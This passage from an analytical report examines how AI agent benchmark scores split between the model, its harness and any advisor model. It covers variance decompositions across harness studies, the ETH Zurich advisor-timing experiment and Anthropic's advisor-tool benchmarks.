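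The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists a model's access to tools as a possible source of large-scale risk, and it counts "other AI models/systems" as tools. The code also calls for model elicitation, which is technical work to bring out the full range of abilities that a model can likely reach. A good evaluation must also have external validity, which means that its results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

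Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that signatories who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says that providers of the models with the greatest potential risks must consider their use in agents, and refers them to the code's entries on tools and on interactions with other AI systems. A safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the code and requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that tests do not underestimate what a model can do.

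Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reaches a similar position without mentioning advisors. A model crosses its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team would have no reason to limit itself to one model in a bare harness. It could pay for thousands of attempts, write its own software and have a second model check the first one's work. A test that excluded these methods would not measure what the threshold describes.

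The arguments from risk and from usefulness differ on whether to allow task-specific harnesses. Chollet's rule excludes them, which makes sense if the aim is to predict performance on tasks nobody prepared for. But attackers can spend months building a harness for a single purpose, so an evaluator who wants a realistic upper estimate has to try the same. Poetiq's specialised solver would be a questionable guide to Gemini's general ability, but it is a good example of how much a determined outsider can add to a model without retraining it.

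The evaluator also has to decide how much help to assume. Spending 38 times as much per puzzle is realistic for a state programme but perhaps not for someone working alone. A better advisor may also come out after the test, and the estimate of what the executor can do with help will then be too low.

It is also hard to decide what to compare the result with. If an executor can complete a dangerous task only by following a stronger advisor that is already on sale, releasing the executor adds little danger. The relevant figure is how much more people can do with the new model than without it. For the "without" case, Anthropic's weapons threshold uses something like a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model might appear to add only a little, even as the total danger became large. The 2023 baseline avoids this, but the threshold then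 measures what AI has made possible since 2023 rather than what one model contributes.

### Who gets the credit for a system's score

The usual objection to testing the whole system is that nobody can credit the result to one component. If an executor and an advisor solve a task together, the score does not show whether the executor could have solved it alone, whether the advisor did nearly all the work, or whether a better harness would have made the advisor unnecessary.

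A company that wants to buy an agent needs to know how well it works and what it costs. The ARC Prize community leaderboard lists DreamTeam, a system with six agent roles, at 38.1 percent and $18,000. It lists Retrodict, which checks its theories against a record of the game before acting, at 99.9 percent and $654. If both figures are accurate, a buyer can choose Retrodict without understanding why it did better. But the scores are self-reported, and Retrodict appeared more than two months later, when its maker may have had a stronger model, so they would be poor evidence that six roles are worse than one.

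The objection is stronger when somebody wants to change part of the system. A developer using Anthropic's advisor tool can replace either model by editing its name, but can't tell from one pair's score how another pair would do. Five executors, five advisors and four harnesses make 100 possible systems, too many for most evaluators to test properly. To predict how the untested systems would do, evaluators need to know something about the parts.

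It is also easy to credit the wrong part. Symbolica's results on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles look at first like evidence for sub-agents:

| Model | Score alone | Score in Symbolica's system | Cost per puzzle, alone and in the system | Average agents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 and $6.94 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.33% | 70.27% | $2.05 and $5.03 | not reported |
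| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 and $10.40 | 1.4 |

Opus 4.5 gained the most, at 21 percentage points. But it averaged 1.4 agents per attempt, including the first, so more than half of its attempts used no sub-agent. Opus 4.6 used sub-agents much more often and gained 6 points, although it had less room to improve. A good part of Opus 4.5's gain probably came from running code, and some may have come from a larger allowance for reasoning, since the run without Symbolica's system had a limit of 32,000 tokens.

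Symbolica reports that Chakravorty and colleagues built a Python harness for GPT-5.2 that could not start sub-agents, and that it scored 68.33 percent. Symbolica's own system, which could start sub-agents, scored 70.27 percent, a difference of about two puzzles out of 120. The two harnesses differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from being able to write and test programs, and little from the other instances it could call.

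## The case for treating model and setup as separate factors

An unassisted test and a whole-system test each score one combination of model and setup. The score alone doesn't show how the same model would do in another setup, or how another model would do in the same one. A third view is that evaluators comparing models should either give them all the same setup, or vary the setup on purpose and report how much each factor matters.

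Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend this view and go further, claiming that on long tasks the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does. They restrict the claim to tasks that need many steps of tool use and error recovery, and to leading models of similar ability. They accept that the choice of model will matter most if one model is far better than the rest.

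Their theoretical argument comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. A model gets feedback on its mistakes only through the harness, so if the harness drops a failed test result at step 10, the model may act on wrong information for the next 40 steps. This explains how a harness can matter a great deal on a long task, but not why it should matter more than the model, since a better model may detect that the result is missing and run the test again.

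### Model, harness and interaction

An invented example shows how to distinguish the effect of the model from the effect of the setup. Models A and B fix software bugs, first alone and then with a search sub-agent that looks through the code and returns the relevant passages.

| Invented scores | Without sub-agent | With sub-agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Model B | 47 | 57 | 52 |
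| Average | 48.5 | 54.5 | 51.5 |

Model A leads by 3 points without the sub-agent, and model B leads by 5 with it. Perhaps A already searches well, while B fills its context with irrelevant files and so gains more from handing the search to the sub-agent.

The variance of the four scores is their average squared distance from the overall mean of 51.5, which comes to 13.25. It splits exactly into three parts:

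total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the setup averages + interaction

The model averages are each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the model's part is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The setup averages are each 3 from the mean, so the setup's part is 3 squared, or 9. The remaining 4 is the interaction, which measures how far the scores depart from a simple sum of the two effects. For B with the sub-agent, the simple sum is 51.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 55, but it scored 57. Every score in the table is 2 points above or below its simple sum, and 2 squared is 4. With no interaction, the sub-agent would add the same number of points to both models' scores, so their order could not change.

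Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. One is the locked-harness design, in which every model runs in the same specified harness. ARC Prize's launch rule used this design and switched off outside help for everyone. The resulting ranking is sound, but only for that harness. Model A would rank first if the sub-agent were disabled for every model, while B would rank first if it were enabled.

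In a factorial design, the evaluator runs every model in every harness, with the same tasks, limits and scoring throughout. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the variance across harnesses for each model, the variance across models for each harness, and the number of times two models swap ranks between harnesses. They also want the interaction between model and harness compared with the variation between repeated runs. With a single run of each combination, evaluators can't distinguish an interaction from chance.

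### A search sub-agent on SWE-bench Pro

Zhang and colleagues report a real case similar to the invented example. It involves SWE-bench Pro, which gives an agent a software project and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the agent's fix. They report that adding a search sub-agent called WarpGrep reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because a second model does part of the work, this case bears directly on consultation, unlike most of the evidence about harnesses.

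However, Zhang and colleagues also report that WarpGrep raises scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If every model gains nearly the same amount, there is almost no interaction between model and setup. Two models that both used WarpGrep would keep their order unless they had started within about a tenth of a point of each other. The order could also change if only one of them had WarpGrep, but that would show only that the sub-agent raises scores. The example is therefore weak evidence for the interaction it is meant to illustrate. The numbers come from a leaderboard run by Morph, the company that makes WarpGrep.

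A change of harness gives a starker comparison on the same leaderboard. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness (45.9 percent) to Claude Code (55.4 percent). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public results like these can't isolate a cause, because different teams with different budgets built the harnesses, so they ran their own experiment.

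### Three models in three harnesses

The experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 tasks. The minimal harness kept the whole history in order, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full harness also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could go back to an earlier checkpoint. The specification lists no second model, so this was a test of setup and not of consultation. Each combination attempted all 100 tasks twice, and the average percentages solved were:

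| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses averaged 18.5 and the variance across models 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. In the run logs, models in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of earlier results, while the full harness caught failed edits and tests that had not really run. This may explain why the harness had the larger effect.

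The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, and designed three harnesses to differ, a combination that tends to produce a high ratio. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 holds generally.

They also count six changes of order out of a possible nine. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200, and in each case the two models had tied in the first run. The change between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 is better supported, since Kimi led by 2.5 points in the improved harness and GLM led by 5 in the full one.

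### Does the setup matter more than the model?

Model and setup seem to matter almost equally in one later study. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 350 programming tasks, the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

The 29.4-point spread comes from running nine models in one harness, OpenClaw, where scores ranged from 48.6 percent (Seed 2.0-mini) to 78.0 percent (GPT 5.5). The 27.4-point spread comes from a separate experiment that ran one small model, Qwen 3.6-flash, in five harnesses. With the stronger GLM 5.1, the same five harnesses differed by only 12.5 points, so 27.4 is the larger of two results. Each spread also depends heavily on one poor performer. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the spread across models drops to 16.6 points, and without the weakest harness, the spread for Qwen drops to 18.6. Each combination was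 run once.

GLM 5.1 beat Qwen in all five harnesses, so a test that ran both models in the same harness would have ranked them correctly whichever harness it used. A leaderboard that let each developer choose a harness might have ranked Qwen higher, because Qwen scored 66.0 percent in OpenClaw and GLM scored 60.9 percent in the nanobot harness.

Two larger studies tested more combinations of models and harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and ran each combination once. No harness was best for all ten models. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of them, and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, which suggests that the setup may matter less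 as models improve. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, still varied by 9 points in the share of tasks it completed in full.

*When Agents Fail*, by a different group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), crossed four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks and repeated every task four times. On 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36 percent in the harness Codex CLI and MiniMax M3 solved 31 percent. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32 percent and MiniMax solved 63 percent. With so few tasks, DeepSeek's 5-point lead in Codex CLI could be luck, but the 36-point shift toward MiniMax between the two harnesses is hard to explain by luck.

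*When Agents Fail* also distinguishes doing a task badly from failing to finish the run properly or hand over a usable result. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose from a library of skills and produce files, MiniMax scored 36 out of 100 in Codex CLI. Just over a third of its attempts ended properly, and those averaged about 95. The 36 is therefore a very misleading measure of MiniMax's ability, since most attempts failed because of how the model and harness worked together.

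Applying the decomposition from the invented example to the published scores in these studies gives the following rounded shares of the variance. The last column also includes variation due to chance.

| Study and tasks | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, programming | 2 × 5 | 41% | 51% | 9% |
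| Yao and colleagues, eight strongest models | 8 × 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| *When Agents Fail*, programming | 4 × 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| *When Agents Fail*, VitaBench (customer services) | 4 × 4 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| *When Agents Fail*, LOCA-Bench (planning with long histories) | 4 × 4 | 9% | 67% | 23% |

These studies support the claim that the setup can matter as much as the model when the models are similar, but not a general claim that it matters more, because the harness's share ranges from 3 to 88 percent. In *Harness-Bench*, the harness's and model's shares are nearly equal among the eight strongest models, but the model's share becomes much larger when two weaker models are added. The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. On LOCA-Bench, every model did best in Codex CLI, and MiniMax scored 87 percent there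 compared with 13 percent in another harness. On VitaBench, the harness made little difference.

### Harness changes compared with reruns

Luck could account for many of the smaller differences between harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then measured luck by repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically flipped 13 percent of tasks between pass and fail. Switching harness also flipped 13 percent, and switching model flipped 26 percent.

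The seven models passed between 10 and 38 of the 45 tasks, so it's unsurprising that the model mattered more than the harness. The comparison with reruns is harder to reconcile with the view that the harness matters. One of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarises the history, yet Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 tasks in it, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues had found that their models scored at least 8.5 points lower in a minimal harness than in the full one. Evidently, a polished product with few features can perform differently from a baseline that researchers stripped down for an experiment.

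Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, likely because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. In the decomposition, most of what they found is interaction, which an average over models would have hidden.

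### Separating model from harness in Pokémon Emerald

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard test to avoid the mix of games and harnesses in the 2025 Pokémon runs. An agent plays Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, a route divided into 15 milestones, and the test records the agent's time and number of actions. The paper describes every entry along five dimensions: what the model learns about the state of the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and whether it had further training for the task.

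To compare models, they ran five in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human needed 1 hour 22 minutes. To compare harnesses, they put the same kinds of model into Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are built for programming. Agents in those harnesses lost track of where they were in the game. Without any harness of this sort, models made almost no progress.

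The last result is out of date, now that Claude Fable 5 has finished a whole Pokémon game from screenshots. The ranking of the five models also depends on their speed, because the game keeps running while a model thinks. Gemini 3 Flash finished first although it used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

The locked harness contains a path-finding program and sub-agents for battles, puzzles, self-criticism and checking whether a goal has been met. All five models had this help, so unequal help doesn't explain their different times. But the test doesn't show how any of them would do without the sub-agents. The jump from almost no progress to a finished route doesn't show this either, because memory, perception and planning tools were added at the same time. To measure the effect of the sub-agents, an evaluator has to remove them and leave everything else in place.

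The winning entry in the accompanying competition shows how hard it can be to tell which model is being evaluated. Its makers had a language model break the route into parts and write a script for each, then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The networks finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. Because the language model helped before play, the framework records its help as further training, not consultation.

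### Choosing the setups and paying for the grid

The variance measured across harnesses depends on which harnesses are tested, and there is no agreed population to sample from. Zheng and colleagues also ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with a bare connection to the benchmark, in which the model had to write out its changes as a formatted patch. It solved 19.1 percent of the tasks, against 73.4 percent when it could edit the files and the software produced the patch. Most of the patches it wrote were too badly formed to apply. If the study had counted the bare version as a sixth harness, the harness effect for GLM 5.1 would have risen from 12.5 points to 54.3, almost entirely because of formatting.

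Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no measure of how different two harnesses are, and that "comparable" models are hard to identify because the leaderboard scores used to judge them comparable already reflect both model and harness. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by sampling only harnesses that people use, as Liu and Han did, and limiting the claims to those harnesses. The result is narrower but still useful to someone choosing among those products.

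Cost limits the method in practice. The three-by-three experiment cost only $216, but it used 100 tasks and fairly cheap models. In OpenClaw, one run through the 350 tasks cost $1,399 with GPT 5.5 and $1,082 with Claude Opus 4.7. Running those two models twice in each of five harnesses would cost about $25,000 if the other harnesses cost the same. Zheng and colleagues ran 17 of their 45 possible combinations, once each.

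Using fewer tasks saves money but makes real differences harder to detect. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two single runs on 45 tasks would reveal a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, an evaluator could detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting one usually takes even more data.

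An advisor adds another factor to an already expensive grid, but an evaluator needs only four combinations to test whether it changes the ranking of two executors. Each executor runs with and without the advisor, in the same harness, enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance. The studies that swapped whole harnesses cannot answer this question, even where a harness included sub-agents, because everything else in the harness changed too.

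## How much of an assisted score comes from the advisor

In October 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published part of such a test. *Ask Your Advisor* compares one executor's scores with and without one advisor, in the same harness and on the same tasks. The results show how much advice changed that executor's score, but with only one executor they can't show whether advice changes a ranking. The team also varied when the advice arrived, which makes it possible to trace part of the gain to its cause.

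### The ETH Zurich experiment

The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash at low effort, and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The harness was Magentic-One, in which one model instance, the orchestrator, plans the task and instructs the other agents.

The tests used 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 varied command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 tasks from the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which the agent helps a simulated customer. Each condition ran three times on every task, so each SWE-bench result is based on 150 attempts.

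The harness allowed a consultation before each new instruction to the executor, whenever progress stalled, and just before the agent submitted its work. Much like Anthropic's advisor, Pro read the full history and replied with written guidance but used no tools. The main conditions allowed at most four consultations per task.

A controller called ARIA, which is a lookup table rather than a language model, decided which opportunities to use. It sorts situations into 24 types according to how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the executor has already received advice. During training, ARIA sometimes consulted the advisor and sometimes did not in each type of situation, and it recorded the average score for each choice. A solved task scored 1 and a failed one 0, minus a small penalty for each consultation. On SWE-bench the penalty was about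 0.03, so a consultation had to raise the chance of success by roughly 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. The team then froze the table, and ARIA chose whichever option had the higher average for the situation.

The team trained separate controllers for each benchmark on tasks outside the test set and left both language models unchanged. It compared ARIA with several simpler ways of timing the advice. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the cost of one pass through the test set.

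| Condition | When Pro gives advice | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | Never | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Plan | Once, at the start | 24.0% ($10.90) | 24.0% ($11.34) | 70.0% ($5.69) |
| Random | At random opportunities | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| LLM-Router | When the orchestrator asks | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
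| Always | At every opportunity, up to four | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| Heuristic | Near the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| ARIA | When the trained controller chooses | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
| Advisor alone | Pro does the whole task | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

### Performance gap recovered

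Advice raised Flash's score on SWE-bench from 18.0 to 48.0 percent under ARIA. To put such gains on a common scale, the team calculated the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the difference between executor and advisor that the assisted executor makes up:

performance gap recovered = (assisted score − executor's score) / (advisor's score − executor's score)

For SWE-bench this is (48.0 − 18.0) / (62.0 − 18.0), or 68.2 percent. The cost share, which applies the same formula to money, is (22.09 − 11.48) / (45.90 − 11.48), or 30.8 percent. Flash with advice therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap for under a third of the extra cost. Its total bill was 48.1 percent of Pro's, which is higher than the cost share because that share leaves out what Flash costs without advice. Neither cost figure includes training the controller, which took about 150 attempts.

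On these tasks, getting advice from Pro during the work was a better use of it than giving it whole tasks. Giving a random 30.8 percent of the tasks to Pro and the rest to Flash would cost the same as the advice and solve about 31.6 percent. The team also tried three existing methods of dividing tasks between the two models. RouteLLM chooses a model before work starts, and it solved 30.0 percent for $25.03. FrugalGPT starts with Flash and passes the task to Pro if a scoring step rates the result poorly. It solved 31.3 percent for $22.61. AutoMix has Flash's work checked before deciding whether Pro should start again. It solved 52.0 percent but cost $59.68, more than using Pro for everything.

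The 68.2 percent figure depends on Pro's solo score as well as on the advice, so it doesn't measure the advisor's share of the work. If Pro had solved only 50 percent of the tasks alone, the same 30-point gain would have been 94 percent of the gap, even though the advice had helped Flash no more. The figure is also imprecise, because Pro's solo score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points over the three runs. The share would be 75 percent if Pro's true success rate were 58 percent, and 62.5 percent if it were 66 percent.

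Companies publish similar percentages that measure something different. GitHub (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet, with a reviewer from a different model family, closes 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and Opus. Opus's score is the top of that scale, but Opus gives none of the advice. A customer can use the figure to see how close the pair comes to Opus, but not how well the reviewer would do alone. The reviewer may be much stronger than Sonnet, or it may simply make different mistakes.

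According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reaches about 92 percent of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, at 63 percent of the cost and with about one call per task. Without knowing Sonnet 5's score without the advisor, we can't tell how much the advice contributed. On τ²-bench, for example, Flash with ARIA reached 95 percent of Pro's score, but Flash alone reached 74 percent of it.

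### Advice at random moments

A gain from advice could come just from access to a stronger model, or it could depend on getting the advice at the right time. The Random condition separates these explanations. At each opportunity, the harness consulted Pro with a fixed probability (0.49 on SWE-bench), chosen so that Flash would receive about as much advice as under ARIA. The models, the form of the advice and the limit of four calls stayed the same.

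Flash solved 28.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with randomly timed advice, 10 points more than it solved alone. ARIA's timing added another 20 points. ARIA also gave slightly more advice, at 2.78 calls per task compared with 2.53 for Random, but at about 4 points per call the extra quarter of a call would explain only 1 point. The 20-point difference is also large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for Random and 3.5 for ARIA. On these tasks, about a third of the gain therefore came from access to Pro and about two-thirds from the timing.

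None of those 20 points reflect Flash's judgement about when it needed help. The controller decided when to consult Pro, using a 24-row table and signals such as an error message. A leaderboard that listed 48.0 percent under "Gemini 3 Flash" would credit Flash with the controller's decisions. Pro didn't choose the timing either, so the part of the gain that comes from timing should be credited to the harness.

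The team also trained the harness for the benchmark it was tested on. The SWE-bench controllers were trained on about 50 other SWE-bench tasks, chosen because Flash or Pro had solved them. They behaved very differently from the controllers for τ²-bench. On SWE-bench, 53.5 percent of consultations came just before the agent submitted its work, while on τ²-bench 82.2 percent came in the middle of the task. A controller trained for one benchmark might therefore do poorly on the other. Someone who accepts advice from Pro could still object to ARIA because its harness was prepared for a particular test.

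Most of what the SWE-bench controllers learned may be simple. The Heuristic condition, a fixed rule based on Anthropic's recommendations, needed no training, used almost the same number of calls as ARIA and solved 41.3 percent. ARIA's lead of 6.7 points over this rule is 10 attempts out of 150, so it is much less certain than ARIA's lead over Random.

The final check seems to have been especially valuable. The team recorded the probability of each choice while training the controllers, so it could compare similar attempts in which the controller happened to consult or not. When Flash had received no advice and was about to submit work that showed no error, consulting raised its estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from 15 to 85 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though it is probably not zero. Effects at this stage were also positive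 on Terminal-Bench. The team tested 35 such effects without correcting for the number of tests, but the agreement between the two benchmarks makes a lucky result less likely.

Anthropic, by contrast, suggests telling the executor that the advisor adds most of its value on the first call, before the approach is settled. It also advises the executor to look at a few files before that call. The Plan condition isn't a fair test of this advice because its one call came at the very start, when Flash had not yet done anything and Pro had little to go on. The condition gained only 6 points on SWE-bench, and its score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

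### The agent's own requests and constant advice

In the LLM-Router condition, the team removed the controller and let the orchestrator decide when to consult Pro, which is closer to how commercial advisor tools work. The orchestrator had the full record of the task and repeated chances to request help, but it averaged only 0.41 requests per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench. Its requests also came late, with 76 percent of those on τ²-bench made in the last third of the task, compared with 7 percent under ARIA.

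These few requests were still useful. On SWE-bench the orchestrator scored 29.3 percent with its own requests, about the same as Random, using a sixth as many calls. On τ²-bench it scored 87.5 percent and cost only $1.09 more than Flash alone. The comparison with Random doesn't isolate timing, however, because the orchestrator also selected Pro like any other agent in the team, which changed how Pro joined the work. The results therefore don't establish that the agent chose its moments well and merely asked too seldom.

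When the limit was four calls, constant advice did worse than well-timed advice. The Always policy solved 34.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks at nearly the same cost as ARIA. The limit probably explains much of this. The team's probability for Random implies an average of about 5.7 opportunities for advice per SWE-bench task, so Always would often have used up its four calls before the final check.

The team then raised the limit for Always to ten calls, which increased its SWE-bench score by 20.7 points to 54.7 percent. That is higher than ARIA's 48.0 percent, though Always made nearly twice as many calls and cost $27.81 per pass. The team concludes that timing matters more than access or volume alone. This holds when advice is scarce, but on SWE-bench a developer who could afford more calls would have scored higher by asking at every opportunity. The higher limit added 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench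 but lowered the score on τ²-bench.

The charge for each consultation also had a large effect. When the team recalculated the SWE-bench table with a charge five times as high, ARIA made 1.55 calls per task instead of 2.78 and solved 29.3 percent. Flash advised by Pro therefore scored between 24.0 and 54.7 percent on the same 50 tasks, depending only on when and how often it received advice, so naming both models is not enough to identify the system behind an assisted score.

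### Advice that the executor ignored

An advisor's correct advice can also make no difference if the agent ignores it. When the team classified failed attempts by their main cause, ignored advice accounted for 58 percent of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, or roughly 45 of the 150 attempts. Typically, Pro warned just before the end that the work was off track, and Flash submitted the work anyway.

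Pro, the advisor, also did the classifying, so it was in effect judging whether Flash, the executor, should have followed its advice. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and agreed with Pro's classification on 35, but on only 7 of the 10 from ARIA. In every case they checked where Pro's last message had said the work was off track, they confirmed that Flash had received the message and made no correction.

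Better use of the advice would probably have raised the score, but not by the full 45 attempts. If Flash had solved all of them, it would have scored nearly 80 percent, far above the 62.0 percent that Pro scored alone. Some of the advice must have been wrong, incomplete, or too hard for Flash to carry out.

Ignored advice made up 16 percent of the failures under Random and 71 percent under Always with ten calls. The share rose partly because an executor that gets more advice has more to ignore, and partly because other failures became rarer. When Flash worked alone, 86 percent of its failures came mainly from poor checking, such as accepting a fix that didn't work. There were 70 failures of this kind under Random and 26 under ARIA. On SWE-bench, Pro seems to have contributed mainly by catching mistakes in work that Flash had treated as finished, and whether that helped depended on whether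 Flash reopened the work.

### Weaker results on Terminal-Bench

The timing of advice made little measurable difference on Terminal-Bench. ARIA recovered 44.4 percent of the gap and solved 34.7 percent of the tasks, the same as Heuristic and slightly fewer than Always. It beat Random by 4 points, but both conditions had a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Any kind of regular advice still helped, since Flash alone solved 21.3 percent.

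The researchers suggest that a controller works best when similar decisions recur from task to task, but Terminal-Bench is deliberately varied. The controller also had only 27 tasks to learn from. The team removed training tasks that neither model solved in six attempts but kept such tasks in the test set, where they made up 15 of the 50. Pro is unlikely to give good advice on a task it can't do itself, so better timing could not have helped much on those.

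ARIA recovered 80.6 percent of the gap on τ²-bench, more than on SWE-bench. Random advice recovered 52 percent, so access to Pro accounted for a larger share of the gain than on SWE-bench. The evidence about timing is weaker here because ARIA led Random by about 9 conversations out of 120, and Random gave 12 percent less advice.

### Anthropic's advisor benchmarks

Anthropic's figures are for the product it sells, in which the executor decides when to call the advisor. The largest gain in its launch announcement is on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. BrowseComp has 1,266 problems, so luck can't explain a difference that large. Haiku with advice scored 29 percent below Sonnet alone, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58 percent, but Haiku with advice cost 85 percent less per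 task.

The other headline result is much smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with Opus as its advisor and cost 11.9 percent less per task. Adding a more expensive model can lower the total cost if a good plan saves the executor a lot of unnecessary work. Anthropic says the advisor tool works best when it reduces tool calls and shortens the conversation.

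But the footnotes to the announcement show that the advisor was not the only difference between the two Sonnet runs. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons before answering. In the run with the advisor, Anthropic turned thinking off and added its suggested instructions for coding. Turning off thinking would normally save money, so it may account for some or all of the 11.9 percent saving. It may also have lowered the score, in which case the advice added more than 2.7 points. The added instructions, which include looking around before starting to write and saving work before finishing, could have raised the score apart from any advice. Separating these effects would require more runs.

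The comparison for Haiku on BrowseComp is cleaner. Thinking was off in both runs and Haiku did not receive the extra coding instructions, so most of the 21.5-point gain probably comes from adding the advisor tool. Sonnet's improvement on the same benchmark is harder to attribute to the advisor, because Sonnet got the coding instructions along with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic gave neither executor the extra instructions and kept thinking off throughout. It reports that Sonnet scored higher and cost less with the advisor than alone.

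Even a clean comparison with thinking off doesn't show how much of the gain Haiku could have achieved without a second model, by using some of the advisor's budget for its own reasoning. A run with thinking on would show this. The announcement also compares the assisted scores with Haiku and Sonnet alone but not with Opus alone, so readers can't calculate the performance gap recovered. Anthropic does recommend that developers run their own tasks with the executor alone, the advisor alone, and the two together.

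Later tests by Anthropic show that assisted scores are sensitive to prompt wording. A short reminder, sent when the model had not called the advisor in its first turn, raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. The optional instructions that require an advisor call before the first edit raised Haiku's score on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 points, but a close variant lowered the score on a browsing benchmark by about 4 points.

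These effects are larger than the 2.7 points that Anthropic reported for Sonnet with an advisor. The effect of the setup also depends on the model, since giving every executor the same reminder would help Haiku and slightly hurt Opus.

Timing also matters. When executors normally first called the advisor in the seventh turn or later, a reminder in the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic suggests that an early call gives the advisor little to work with and can replace a later, better one. That fits the poor result of the Plan condition in Zurich, although Anthropic describes only a correlation.

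### Dividing the credit between the models

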